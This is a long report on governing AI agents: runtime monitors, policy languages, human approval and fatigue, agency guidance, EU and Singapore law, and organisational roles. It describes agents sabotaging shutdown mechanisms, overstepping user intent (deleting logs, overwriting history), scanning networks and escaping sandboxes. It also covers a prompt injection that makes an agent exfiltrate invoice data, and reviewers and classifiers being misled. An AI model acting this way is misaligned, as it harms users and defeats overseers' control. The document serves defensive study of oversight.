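*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests a monitor that tracks an agent's history. In the main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. A hidden instruction in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. It has permission to use the sending tool, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name looks ordinary.

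The monitor uses data-flow tracking to compare the origins of the file's contents with the user's restriction, and returns a verdict of allowed, violation or unknown. In the tests, a gate blocked both violations and unknowns.

An agent running on a small Llama model carried out forbidden actions in 52 of 120 attacks with the gate off and in 6 with it on. For an agent running on a small Qwen model, the number fell from 58 to 7. With the gate on, the Llama agent completed 100 of 120 legitimate tasks and the Qwen agent completed 106, each four fewer than with it off.

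A further test supports the claim that the history matters. The full monitor caught 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps. Without its record of accumulated state, it caught 16. The researchers wrote both the monitor and the attacks, which came from only 24 templates, so a determined attacker might do better. When they adapted the attacks to the monitor, it caught 60 of the 80.

The monitor also needs complete records. When some were missing, the gate blocked so many uncertain actions that the agent finished only 76.7% of its legitimate tasks. Missing records are likely if agents can write and run their own programs. Kaptein and colleagues point out that an engine may log a whole script as one step, so the path omits everything the script does.

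### Duties, exceptions and priorities

Some company rules require a follow-up to an action. For example, an agent that installs software may have to notify the CISO. Rego and Cedar, two established policy-as-code languages, let an engineer specify whether to allow or block an action, but they have no built-in way to express these follow-up duties.

*Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype called AgenticRei. "Deontic" means concerned with duty and permission. As well as permissions and prohibitions, the prototype's policies can contain obligations, dispensations that waive an obligation, and priorities that settle which of two conflicting rules applies. The prototype can also reason about categories, so a ban on reading health records automatically covers a genetic test result if someone has classified genetic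 tests as health records.

In their payments example, an agent may not make a high-value payment on its own. Treasury approval overrides the ban but creates a duty to file a report with the US financial-crime authority within 15 days. A dispensation waives the report for exempt customers.

The published code doesn't quite match that description. It ties the reporting duty to the treasury's approval rather than to the legal reporting threshold. It also permits only payments with treasury approval and denies everything else by default, so on its own it would block even small purchases without that approval. A real policy would presumably include another rule for small payments. Still, specialists wrote this short example, and a company with hundreds of rules should expect worse mismatches.

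Joshi and colleagues also try to prevent what they call authority creep, in which staff raise an agent's limits little by little until it has far more power than anyone decided to give it. If the payment threshold is part of the policy, raising it leaves a record, and the company can require a more senior person to approve the change. Software does useful governance work here, though it doesn't stop the senior person from approving too easily.

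Testing so far has covered little except speed. Each decision took less than 10 milliseconds on one machine. The check on approvers' credentials was simulated. The system also can't force an agent to fulfil a duty. It sends the agent the duty as text, sets a deadline and raises an alarm if the agent misses it, but by then the payment has already gone out.

### Rules in plain English

Most people who know what an agent should be allowed to do can't write in any of these languages. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) found the effects of this in a review of 59 papers, 21 production agent systems and 26 security plugins, as of April 2026. Of the 21 systems, 16 let people set boundaries such as permitted folders, 15 asked for approval at runtime, and 14 let people write policies.

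Ordinary users wrote their policies mostly in plain English, in files that the agent reads. Five of the 14 production policy layers relied on the agent's model to follow such text, which is how the airline agents paid despite having the 72-hour rule. The policies that software enforced reliably were mostly in configuration files or code, which developers and administrators write. So a purchasing rule that a head of procurement writes personally is likely to be in plain English, the form least certain to work.

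A language model could translate a rule written in English into code, but somebody would have to check the result. Wang, Li and Tian cite a system called AgentSpec, whose generated rules missed nearly 30% of the necessary constraints.

They also found that none of the 21 systems used a model to judge whether an action matched the user's intent, and took this as large-scale evidence that human participation is more reliable. The inference is weak, because companies may favour approval prompts simply because they are cheap to build or leave the decision with the customer. The finding is also out of date, since OpenAI and Anthropic now use models to judge whether their coding agents' actions should go ahead.

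In OpenAI's version, Auto-review, a separate agent reviews any action that would cross the sandbox boundary, considering the user's intent and a written security policy (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*). According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, a company can insert its own policy text, which overrides any policy text written by individual users.

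This makes a plain-English rule harder for the working agent to ignore, because the agent no longer decides whether the rule applies to its own action. It also helps with rules that fail Koch's test of determinacy but need a decision before the agent acts, such as a ban on deleting anything the user didn't mean to delete, which an allowlist can't express. The reviewer correctly refused 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent went further than the user wanted, but Trębacz and colleagues found cases in which it could be misled into approving commands. They don't expect this kind of system to provide firm guarantees.

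Anthropic's equivalent, auto mode, has a similar weakness. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that applies more than twenty written rules, with exceptions that customers can edit. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" some proposed code changes hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

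### Sending the decision to a person

Koch sends ambiguous or high-impact decisions to a person by default. This works best when the person has knowledge that the software lacks, such as whether an odd invoice matches a job that took place. In the ROGUE-AI replications, confirmation prevented all the harm, but the user was simulated and always knew which actions the task required.

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve almost all permission prompts. The acceptance rate was 93% in Anthropic's engineering account and 97% in the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026).

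These rates alone don't prove that people are careless. If 98 of every 100 requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer approves 98% of requests. OpenAI's automated reviewer approves about 99%. Anthropic contrasts the 97% with the 39% of Claude's plans that users reject, but people reject plans for many reasons unrelated to danger, such as disliking the design.

Better evidence comes from an experiment that Anthropic commissioned with 1,053 paid testers. While they worked on a coding task, a research vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

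People refused only six commands that the classifier had allowed, so using both would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. In the economists' terms, human approval and the classifier were close substitutes here, but the classifier worked much better.

The testers also seem to have become less attentive as they answered more prompts, an effect called approval fatigue. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Unless the vendor randomized the timing of these commands, some of the drop could be because testers who reached 50 prompts were less careful to begin with.

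Anthropic ran the study in support of a product change, and the testers weren't working on their own projects. Someone protecting their employer's live database might review more carefully. In its earlier engineering account, Anthropic advised against replacing careful human review with auto mode on high-stakes systems. That advice is compatible with the experiment, which measured how well people review in practice, not how well they can review when they try.

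### How fatigue removes the control altogether

Tired users approve prompts carelessly and also turn them off. About half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own users had allowed every command beginning with "python", which in effect lets an agent run any Python program it can write.

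*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt gave too little information (some cases involved both). For instance, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the user is approving whatever the script contains.

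Software can make this worse by treating a run of approvals as a lasting preference. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?* They found that people's scrutiny varied with trust, time pressure and the importance of the task, and they warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue. Someone who approves an action when tired may not want the agent to repeat it later without asking.

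The most obvious remedy is to ask for approval less often. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate OpenAI's internal use with a snapshot of 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. The automated reviewer handled the other 720 and denied seven. The agent found a safer alternative for four of those, so a person had to be asked about three. The sandbox removed much of the need for approval, and OpenAI advises customers who get too many reviews to fix the sandbox's boundary before making the reviewer more lenient.

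### What helps a person refuse

Showing reviewers more information seems to help. Hossain and colleagues split 80 volunteers equally among four displays and gave each volunteer 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
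| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's original restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

In the invoice example, the last display would show that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and was about to send it to the auditor. Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers the facts, not from how the facts were arranged. The further gain from arranging them is uncertain, because the adjusted improvement was 7.9 percentage points with a 95% credible interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse.

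Even with the best display, volunteers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests in a study where half the requests were unsafe. Reviewers would have less reason to stay alert in normal work, where nearly all requests are fine. The best display also made no difference when the violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps. Reviewers approved 7 of 30 such requests with either the log or the rearranged facts. These cases are also difficult for software, so passing them to a person doesn't guarantee a better answer.

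*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether people can get around this by writing their own rules in advance. In the study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

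One group approved or denied every action and blocked 59.6% of the overreach. A second group decided only the cases a model referred to it and blocked 53.9%. A third group first wrote standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, and blocked about 40%.

The rules did badly mainly because people chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, which postponed the decision until the assistant acted. They then tended to say yes, and had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group. Fatigue alone can't explain this, because these participants answered fewer prompts than those who approved every action (10.9 on average, against 18). Perhaps setting a rule made them feel the risky part was over.

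Some participants joined the rule-writing group later without random assignment, and the difference between that group and the model-assisted group wasn't statistically reliable after correction for multiple tests. But all three groups reported feeling a high degree of control, including the group that blocked the least.

A company can make the same choice as Yan's participants by requiring human approval for every payment, message and deletion. Such a policy settles hardly anything, because someone still has to decide each case, usually with less time than the people who wrote the policy had.

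### Responsibility without control

Suppose the company with the procurement agent requires approval from its head of procurement for every order above EUR 5,000, and 300 such orders arrive each day. At 33 seconds each, the median for Hossain's best display, reviewing them would take two and three-quarter hours. If the head of procurement can spare only half an hour, each order gets six seconds. With the least informative display, the volunteers took 16 seconds and approved more than half of the unsafe requests.

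The approval log would still look complete, with a name and a time beside every order. If an order was fraudulent, the company could blame the person who approved it, even though that person would have had almost no chance of stopping it. Kaptein and colleagues argue similarly that a company could satisfy the letter of the EU AI Act's oversight requirement but defeat its purpose by sending every action to a human reviewer.

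An approver needs enough time and information to spot a bad request, and must be able to refuse it without being overruled by a manager who wants faster sign-off. The approver also needs some power over the agent. A head of procurement who keeps seeing orders to the same suspicious supplier should be able to remove that supplier from the approved list, reduce the agent's access or stop the agent, rather than having to refuse each order separately. Without that power, they don't meet the definition of an accountable owner, even if their name is in the risk register.

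Approving orders individually is also a poor way to enforce some rules. A reviewer who sees one order at a time could approve a thousand reasonable purchases without noticing that they all went to the same supplier. For the fairness rule, the company would do better to have someone review a quarter's orders together, with the authority to change how the agent ranks suppliers.

The company can test whether its approvers stop forbidden orders by borrowing the method of Anthropic's experiment. With the approvers' agreement, it would occasionally insert forbidden orders that can't go through even if approved, and count how many are refused. If the approvers let most of them through, a reminder to pay attention is unlikely to help for long. The company would do better to let code handle the clear cases and send people few enough of the rest that they can read them.

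## What official guidance and law ask of organisations

Companies mostly decide for themselves whether to test their approvers, because the main official guidance on AI agents is voluntary. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published in May 2026, six national cyber agencies ask mostly for engineering. The complaint that paperwork crowds out engineering would apply more to guidance focused on policies and registers, since following it might leave companies less time to build controls.

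### Counting what the six agencies recommend

The Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies sort the risks of agents into five groups and give a hypothetical example of each.

| Risk group | What goes wrong | The agencies' example |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than it needs, or someone steals its identity | An attacker takes over a minor tool that a procurement agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments |
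| Design and configuration | The set-up is insecure from the start | A support agent relies on permissions that the system checked only at start-up |
| Behaviour | An agent pursues its goal in an unintended way, or someone manipulates it | An insider asks a patching agent to "clean up the firewall logs" as well, and it deletes them |
| Structural | A failure spreads between connected agents and tools | Agents hand a vague task back and forth until the system runs short of resources, then accept one another's invented results |
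| Accountability | Nobody can trace what caused an action | Several agents handle a faulty payment, and scattered logs hide which of them made the mistake |

In the procurement example, the attacker acts under the agent's identity, so the logs look legitimate and an owner who read them every morning might see nothing wrong. Giving the agent narrower access would have helped more than reviewing the logs.

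The agencies then list 108 recommended practices under 22 headings, plus 14 suggestions about future risks and an appendix of 18 prerequisites. The count below covers only the 108 practices. A practice is organisational if people could complete its main step through decisions, documents, training or review, and technical if someone has to build, configure, train or test software. For example, defining who owns a risk is organisational, while denying access to agents missing from a trusted registry is technical.

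| Stage | Organisational | Technical | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 0 | 14 | 14 |
| Development | 3 | 31 | 34 |
| Deployment | 8 | 15 | 23 |
| Operation | 3 | 34 | 37 |
| All stages | 14 | 94 | 108 |

By this rule, 87% of the practices are technical. About a fifth of those are ways to train or test an agent, and the rest mostly control or record what it does. Some practices could be classified either way. Writing explicit "do-not-do" rules counts as technical here because the rules become part of the agent's instructions, but a company could write them quickly and enforce none of them. Even if ten such practices were reclassified as organisational, the technical ones would still outnumber the organisational ones by more than three to one.

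The number of bullet points doesn't measure effort or importance. Least privilege appears several times in slightly different words, which inflates the technical total. Deciding who owns a risk may also take far longer than setting a rate limit. A retailer that buys its agent can leave much of the design and development work to the supplier, but even among the 60 practices for deployment and operation, 49 are technical.

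The headings don't reliably show which kind of work the agencies want. "Governance" has three recommendations: maintain policies for autonomous agents, define legal accountability and risk ownership in them, and improve staff's understanding of AI. The four recommendations under "Accountability" are all technical, such as keeping a single audit log of exchanges between agents. The agencies also want organisations to assign clear responsibility for errors the system causes, but they put this under "Human in the loop".

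Their most restrictive advice is organisational, because it concerns whether to use an agent at all, which technical controls can't settle. They want organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and to consider alternatives, including dropping a low-value process. The retailer's refund agent reads customers' accounts and pays out money, so a strict reader might conclude that the retailer shouldn't deploy it.

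The agencies also advise against treating AI security as a separate discipline. A company that adds agents to its existing risk register and incident plans should have less new paperwork than one that sets up a parallel programme.

CISA, one of the two US agencies involved, announced the guidance in a notice that summarises the recommendations as access limits, layered defences, identity management, threat modelling and monitoring, all within existing security frameworks (CISA, 2026). The notice mentions "accountability gaps" as a risk but doesn't recommend naming an owner, so someone who read only the notice could easily miss that part of the guidance.

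### What an auditor could check

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI, and outside bodies can certify that an organisation meets it. An auditor looks for an AI policy, assigned responsibilities, assessments of risk and impact, internal audits and management reviews. The standard also lists controls, including event logs, and the organisation has to justify which of them it applies, so the audit can examine more than documents. But the standard doesn't set a refund limit or specify how to enforce one. A certificate would show that the retailer has a process for choosing controls, but it wouldn't show that the retailer's software would reject a £201 refund.

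Singapore's framework is more specific about agents. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the media and technology regulator IMDA, recommends limits built into the system over instructions in a prompt. Compliance is voluntary, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* points out, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

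An auditor could turn several of IMDA's recommendations into tests. IMDA recommends giving each agent its own identity, tied to a supervising agent, a person or a department, and tracking all agents in a central system. The auditor could compare that system's records with the agents actually running. IMDA also recommends refusing an action by default when no approver is available, which the auditor could check by leaving an approval request unanswered. For OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, IMDA advises attempting forbidden actions before deployment to see whether the restrictions work.

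IMDA also suggests measuring how often approvers reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond. It treats a low rejection rate as a possible sign of rubber-stamping. But as with Claude Code's approval rates, an auditor would need to insert some forbidden requests to find out whether approvers are rubber-stamping.

The framework's case studies, which come from the companies involved, show that a well-organised assessment can still contain a mistake. Dayos, an automation company, scores each type of IT ticket by how severe an error would be, whether someone could undo it and whether human review is realistic. Its agent resolves the lowest-risk 60% of tickets without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample of them biweekly. For the next 30%, an engineer must approve the agent's proposed fix. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%.

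Dayos puts password resets in the lowest tier because they are reversible. But an impostor who persuades the agent to reset an employee's password may read the employee's files before anyone reverses the reset. Dayos also treats access requests as low-risk and permission changes as high-risk, although granting access may require changing permissions. An auditor who checked only that Dayos had scored every type of ticket would miss both problems.

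The drug company MSD requires more engineering as an agent gains independence. Its least independent agents go through a light review, while the most independent need technical measures beyond monitoring. MSD is building software to enforce policy at runtime before it permits those higher levels of independence. This saves weeks of engineering on agents that can do little harm, but it works only if someone assesses each agent's independence correctly and notices when it changes.

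IMDA recommends least privilege, but its guidance also includes a case study of Stability Solutions, whose in-house system of 26 agents has access to as much company information as possible. The company describes the extra guardrails it put on its first public-facing agent. An auditor applying least privilege would probably examine the 26 in-house agents first because their access is so broad.

NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) began in February with a promise of voluntary guidelines, work on open protocols, and research into agents' identities and security. At launch it contained nothing that auditors could check. An auditor in the United States could still use NIST's general catalogue of security controls, which covers access and logging but was not written for AI agents such as a refund agent.

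### The dispute over the Berkeley profile

Also in February 2026, the University of California, Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity published a risk-management profile for agents. According to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026), the profile argues that model-centred frameworks can't adequately handle systems that make decisions independently. It extends NIST's AI risk management framework with levels of autonomy, role-based permissions, points for human oversight and emergency shutdowns.

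*Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* (2026), a post on Stanford Law School's website, objects that these controls "assume away the condition they are meant to address". The author, who is promoting a rival catalogue of 48 controls, still calls the profile the most comprehensive public framework for managing agents' risks.

The profile suggests triggers for human intervention, such as the time an agent has spent unsupervised, the number of calls it has made, or a request outside its scope. One objection is that an agent could do damage before it reaches such a threshold. Stanford Law School's post also argues that agents don't work in separate steps where a checkpoint would fit, but its own remedy, an approval gate before sensitive actions, needs those same steps. Tool checks like Jing's already examine one proposed action at a time, so the steps do exist, at least when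 the agent works through predefined tools.

The objection about shutdown is stronger. The profile cites tests in which models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism 79 times out of 100, and it recommends safeguards against this. According to the post, however, the profile doesn't explain how to stop an agent that is working around the shutdown mechanism. Stopping one agent may also leave others running if it has already passed them work and credentials. An auditor could test this by stopping the first agent and checking whether the others can still act.

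The post also criticises the profile for relying on permissions set in advance, when an agent's scope can change as it works. It proposes checking every action against an approved scope in real time. That would catch an agent that went beyond that scope, but someone would still have to set the scope in advance.

### What the law requires of deployers

Many of the EU AI Act's duties apply only to high-risk uses, such as ranking job applicants or assessing people's creditworthiness. The refund agent probably isn't high-risk, but a recruitment agent like X0PA's, another company in IMDA's case studies, probably would be if an employer used it in the EU to shortlist candidates.

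Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, an organisation that uses a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions and monitor how the system performs. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must keep any automatic logs that it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

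Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment and credit. An employer therefore needs to check the Act's amended text before relying on either date. A broader duty to ensure staff understand the AI they use took effect in February 2025, though the Commission's proposal would weaken it.

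The retailer has legal duties even if its agent isn't high-risk. Because the agent reads customers' accounts, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and its UK counterpart apply. Article 32 requires "appropriate technical and organisational measures" to protect personal data, and doesn't rank one kind above the other. Where appropriate, the measures must include a process for regularly testing them.

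Financial regulators can ask for more. Singapore's central bank and financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), issued guidelines on AI risk in October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all AI technologies, and the effort expected is proportionate to the risk, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026). CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that an institution remains accountable for AI in its services even if another company built or runs it. A bank would therefore remain accountable for an agent it bought from another company.

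None of the expectations in the MAS guidelines has taken effect yet. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, those for oversight and risk-management systems start in October 2027, and those for controls across an AI system's life cycle start in October 2028. MAS is therefore asking for governance a year before the full set of controls, which makes sense because a bank has to know which agents it has before it can control them. But a bank that eased off after the first deadline would have the full registers and weak controls that Wilson complains about.

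MAS has not yet settled whether AI agents need extra guidance and plans to consult the industry on this in 2027, according to *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (Tan, 2026). In July, MAS and financial companies proposed a framework for safeguards that work while an agent is running, as described in *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (Rahmat Lim, 2026).

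In November the head of MAS, Chia Der Jiun, warned consumers not to give agents the login details for their financial accounts, because safeguards were still too weak. Goh (2026), in *Don't give AI agents your financial accounts login details*, reports that MAS will develop a "know your agent" protocol that lets banks check an agent's identity and authority. A written rule can do little by itself here, because a bank may be unable to tell an agent from a customer if the agent logs in with the customer's password.

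### Two tests of liability for weak safeguards

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). No court has ruled on the claim.

If the case depends on what was foreseeable, OpenAI's own records could matter a great deal. They show that its staff saw an agent scanning the network two weeks before the attack, which California could use to argue that the company had a warning. OpenAI could cite the service it rebuilt in early July as evidence that it took other warnings seriously. Good records can therefore hurt a company that doesn't act on them. But a company that stopped keeping them would be less likely to notice the next problem in time, so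 companies have reason to act on alerts rather than collect fewer.

The European Commission may test another law, the AI Act. On 4 December 2026, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month, after both disclosed the incidents in their hacking tests. The Next Web had reported in October that the Commission was asking both companies how they contain and test their models. Since August, the Act has allowed the Commission to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

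The Next Web reports that some lawyers argue the Act's exemption for research covers this kind of testing. If they are right, a company could let an agent escape from a badly built sandbox without breaching the Act, although the victims might still have claims under other laws.

Neither case would settle what the retailer owes a customer, because OpenAI and Anthropic were testing their own models, while the retailer would be using an agent in its ordinary business and might have bought it from someone else. But a ruling for California could make it harder for any company to defend a known weakness by pointing to a policy against exploiting it.

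### Which requirements a document can satisfy

Some requirements call for a document and others for a mechanism, but several need a person with the time and authority to do the work.

| Requirement | Where it comes from | What would satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| Define legal accountability and risk ownership | Six agencies | A policy that names who is responsible |
| Adopt an AI policy | ISO/IEC 42001 | An approved document that people can find |
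| Give oversight to competent people | EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Trained staff who can intervene |
| Audit how well people oversee agents | Singapore's framework | Someone who examines their decisions |
| Keep automatic logs for six months | EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Working logs and storage |
| Prevent agents from changing their logs | Six agencies | Storage that the agent can't write to |
| Refuse actions when no approver is available | Singapore's framework | A default in the software |
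| Shut an agent down in an emergency | Berkeley profile | A stop control that works on running agents |

A document can satisfy the first requirement in the table even if the person it names has no way to stop the agent. An auditor would need to ask that person to stop the agent to find out whether they can.

One of IMDA's case studies describes a document that software can enforce directly. Terminal 3, a data-privacy company, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that sets which employee records the agent may use and the most it may transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks any that the credential doesn't allow. The hardware enforces whatever limits the director sets, even mistaken ones.

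Many organisations check one another's controls by questionnaire, so even technical controls are assessed through paperwork. Cyber Sierra, a compliance software company, built an agent that answers security questionnaires from past answers, policy documents and a folder of evidence. The company reports that a Hong Kong financial institution used it to cut a task of more than 100 hours to 15 minutes. Savings like that would weaken the argument that paperwork takes time from engineering. But a questionnaire completed by an agent is weaker evidence that anyone has recently looked at the controls, especially if the agent takes its answers from last year's form. A customer who wants to know whether a supplier's refund limit works could ask to watch someone try to exceed it.

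## How organisations divide the work

Before arranging that demonstration, the supplier would have to find out who is responsible for its refund limit, and several people might be. A business manager asked for the agent, a lawyer may have approved the refund policy, an engineer wrote the limit into code, and someone in security reads the alerts.

The retailer has the same mix of people. Its board decides how much loss and disruption the company will tolerate. The head of customer operations is the agent's business owner, who decides what it is for and answers for the results. Platform engineers run the systems it depends on, such as its credentials, logs and connection to the payment system. The CISO sets security requirements and runs the team that responds to attacks. Risk and legal staff turn laws and the board's tolerance into rules, and internal auditors test whether people and software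 follow them. If the retailer bought the agent, the vendor also controls part of it.

Deloitte, which sells advice on this subject, recommends that every significant use of AI have a business owner, a technical owner and a risk-oversight owner. It also recommends mapping who may approve or pause the system, and whom they must consult or inform. With three owners, each may assume that another will act, so Deloitte suggests making one person accountable for the outcome. For the refund agent, that would be the head of customer operations.

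### The three lines

Large companies often sort these roles into "three lines". ICAEW's *Unpicking the three lines*, written for accountants, explains that the first line does the work, the second sets standards and monitors compliance, and the third independently assesses the risks. At the retailer, customer operations and the engineers who run the agent are the first line, risk and legal staff are the second, and internal audit is the third. The board oversees all three.

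The separation exists because people who benefit from fast refunds shouldn't be the only judges of whether the agent is safe. The details vary by company; Unilever, for example, has audit teams in its various jurisdictions and a corporate audit team as a fourth line.

The CISO's team doesn't fit neatly into any one line, because it sets standards when it writes the rules for agents' credentials and helps run the agents when it reads alerts and revokes credentials. If the same people do both, somebody else needs to check whether they respond to alerts properly.

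*Is the Three Lines Model Still Valid in the Agentic Era?* (Serine, 2026) argues that the model still works for agents if each group takes part in the daily process as well as in committees. The business team should be able to state in plain English where the system stops and a person must decide. Risk and compliance staff should set thresholds, such as how much an agent's behaviour may drift before someone reviews it. Auditors should trace real cases from input to action and check whether the human reviewer knew enough to object.

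Agents make all of this harder, partly because a vendor's update can make an audit or a risk assessment out of date. Serine recommends that the business team agree in advance on who decides whether the agent is still acceptable after such an update. The person with that authority, such as a head of customer operations, will probably need an engineer's help to judge the update.

Policy as code also makes it harder to separate setting rules from doing the work. When risk staff write a refund rule that software applies to every payment, a mistake in it can stop refunds for the whole company. The risk staff are then helping to run the process they are supposed to oversee, so someone outside their team should check the rule before it goes live.

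Agents can also extend one department's access to another without a manager's approval. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (Elsayed and Jones, 2026) reports an example from a healthcare worker. An employee who is allowed to read patients' health records builds an agent that runs with that employee's permissions, then shares it with a colleague who is not allowed to see the records. The colleague can now get them by asking the agent. Each person's own permissions still look correct, so an auditor who checked only the staff accounts would find nothing wrong.

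### A committee that approves each agent

Researchers at MIT CISR, which studies how companies manage information systems, describe a firm they call FinCo that set up committees to review proposed uses of AI. Regional committees met monthly to consider low- and medium-risk proposals, and a corporate committee met quarterly to consider high-risk ones.

According to Van der Meulen, Jewer and Levallet (2026), innovation at FinCo had stopped a year later. One low-risk agent prototype, which involved no sensitive data, took six months to get approval. Employees also needed permission from the legal team and a committee to use FinGPT, an internal tool that FinCo had built for safe experimentation.

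Much of the delay comes from how rarely the committee meets. A proposal that arrives at a random time waits about two weeks on average for a monthly meeting and more than six weeks for a quarterly one. Each time the committee asks for an answer at its next meeting, the proposal waits another month or quarter. FinCo could have greatly reduced the delay by letting one qualified person approve low-risk agents between meetings.

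The FinCo case shows the drawbacks of slow approval but not the harm the committees prevented. If they rejected an agent that would have leaked customers' data, there would be no incident to count.

Slow approval can also leave a committee unaware of some agents. *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (Markovic, 2026) summarises an AWS report based on interviews with 154 executives at 128 organisations, some of which still used reviews designed for six-month IT programmes. The report warns that when a two-week experiment has to wait a month for approval, some teams stop asking. The committee then reviews only the agents that other teams submit. AWS benefits from faster approval because it sells the computing services that agents run on, but the warning is plausible.

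The Brazilian bank Bradesco classifies projects to avoid debating each one from scratch. The bank uses a classification tree with three questions: whether a project uses personal data, whether it runs live or in batches, and whether a person must stay involved. Each combination of answers leads to a risk level and a set of controls. If each question has only two possible answers, the bank has just eight combinations to settle in advance.

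At New Zealand's disability ministry, who approves a use of AI depends on its risk. Under rules released in response to an information request (Ministry of Disabled People - Whaikaha, 2026), a business or system owner can approve a minor-risk use. A moderate-risk use needs approval from a deputy chief executive and one other member of the executive team, and anything higher needs approval from the whole team. A separate committee receives reports on risk but doesn't approve individual cases.

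In practice the executive team seems to do more than the rules require. The ministry's register lists 16 AI assistants, nine approved and seven in development, and shows that the executive team endorsed all of them, including four minor-risk tools, one of which is a proofreader. Endorsing 16 assistants may take very little time, but staff can create their own, and the executives could not keep endorsing them individually if hundreds appeared. The ministry didn't say how long approvals take. Its assistants mostly draft or check text for staff to review, so we can learn little from them about agents that pay refunds.

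### Business units that govern their own agents

Approval can be much faster when the department that wants an agent can approve it itself. The Australian Government leaves the decision with each agency but provides central advice. In June 2026 the Digital Transformation Agency (2026) announced a six-member AI Review Committee to advise on high-risk, sensitive or novel uses before agencies deploy them. The advice isn't binding, and agencies remain responsible for their own risks.

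An agency may still find the committee's advice hard to ignore, because the members include the privacy commissioner and the national cyber security coordinator. If the agency went against that advice and something went wrong, it would have to justify its decision. The committee also examines serious incidents, but only after the agency has finished its own response. These reviews help other agencies learn from the incident, but the agency needs its own people who can stop the system.

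Separate teams can repeat one another's mistakes. Arcjet's *The two speeds of AI agent runtime security* reports conversations with security leaders at five organisations, including a bank and a manufacturer. At one of them, staff simulated attacks and found that product teams had each built their own defences against prompt injection and made many of the same errors. The security team had no common way to enforce a fix.

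This company did the work of building several separate defences, but they shared weaknesses, so an attack that worked on one product could also work on the next. Arcjet sells shared controls for agents and so has an interest in telling this story, but Uber had a similar problem.

Uber has more than 10,000 internal software services, and each team used to work out for itself how to connect its agents to them. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *How Uber Runs 60,000 AI Agent Tasks Per Week With MCP*, this produced hundreds of one-off connections, and Uber could not see which data the agents were using. A careful team could presumably build a safe connection, but nobody could confirm that every team had.

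### A platform team that builds shared controls

Uber put a gateway between its agents and its services. The engineers who own each service choose which of its functions agents may use, and the platform team runs the gateway. Changes go through code review and a security scan before they take effect. The gateway also removes personal information from results and blocks agents from changing data in critical services.

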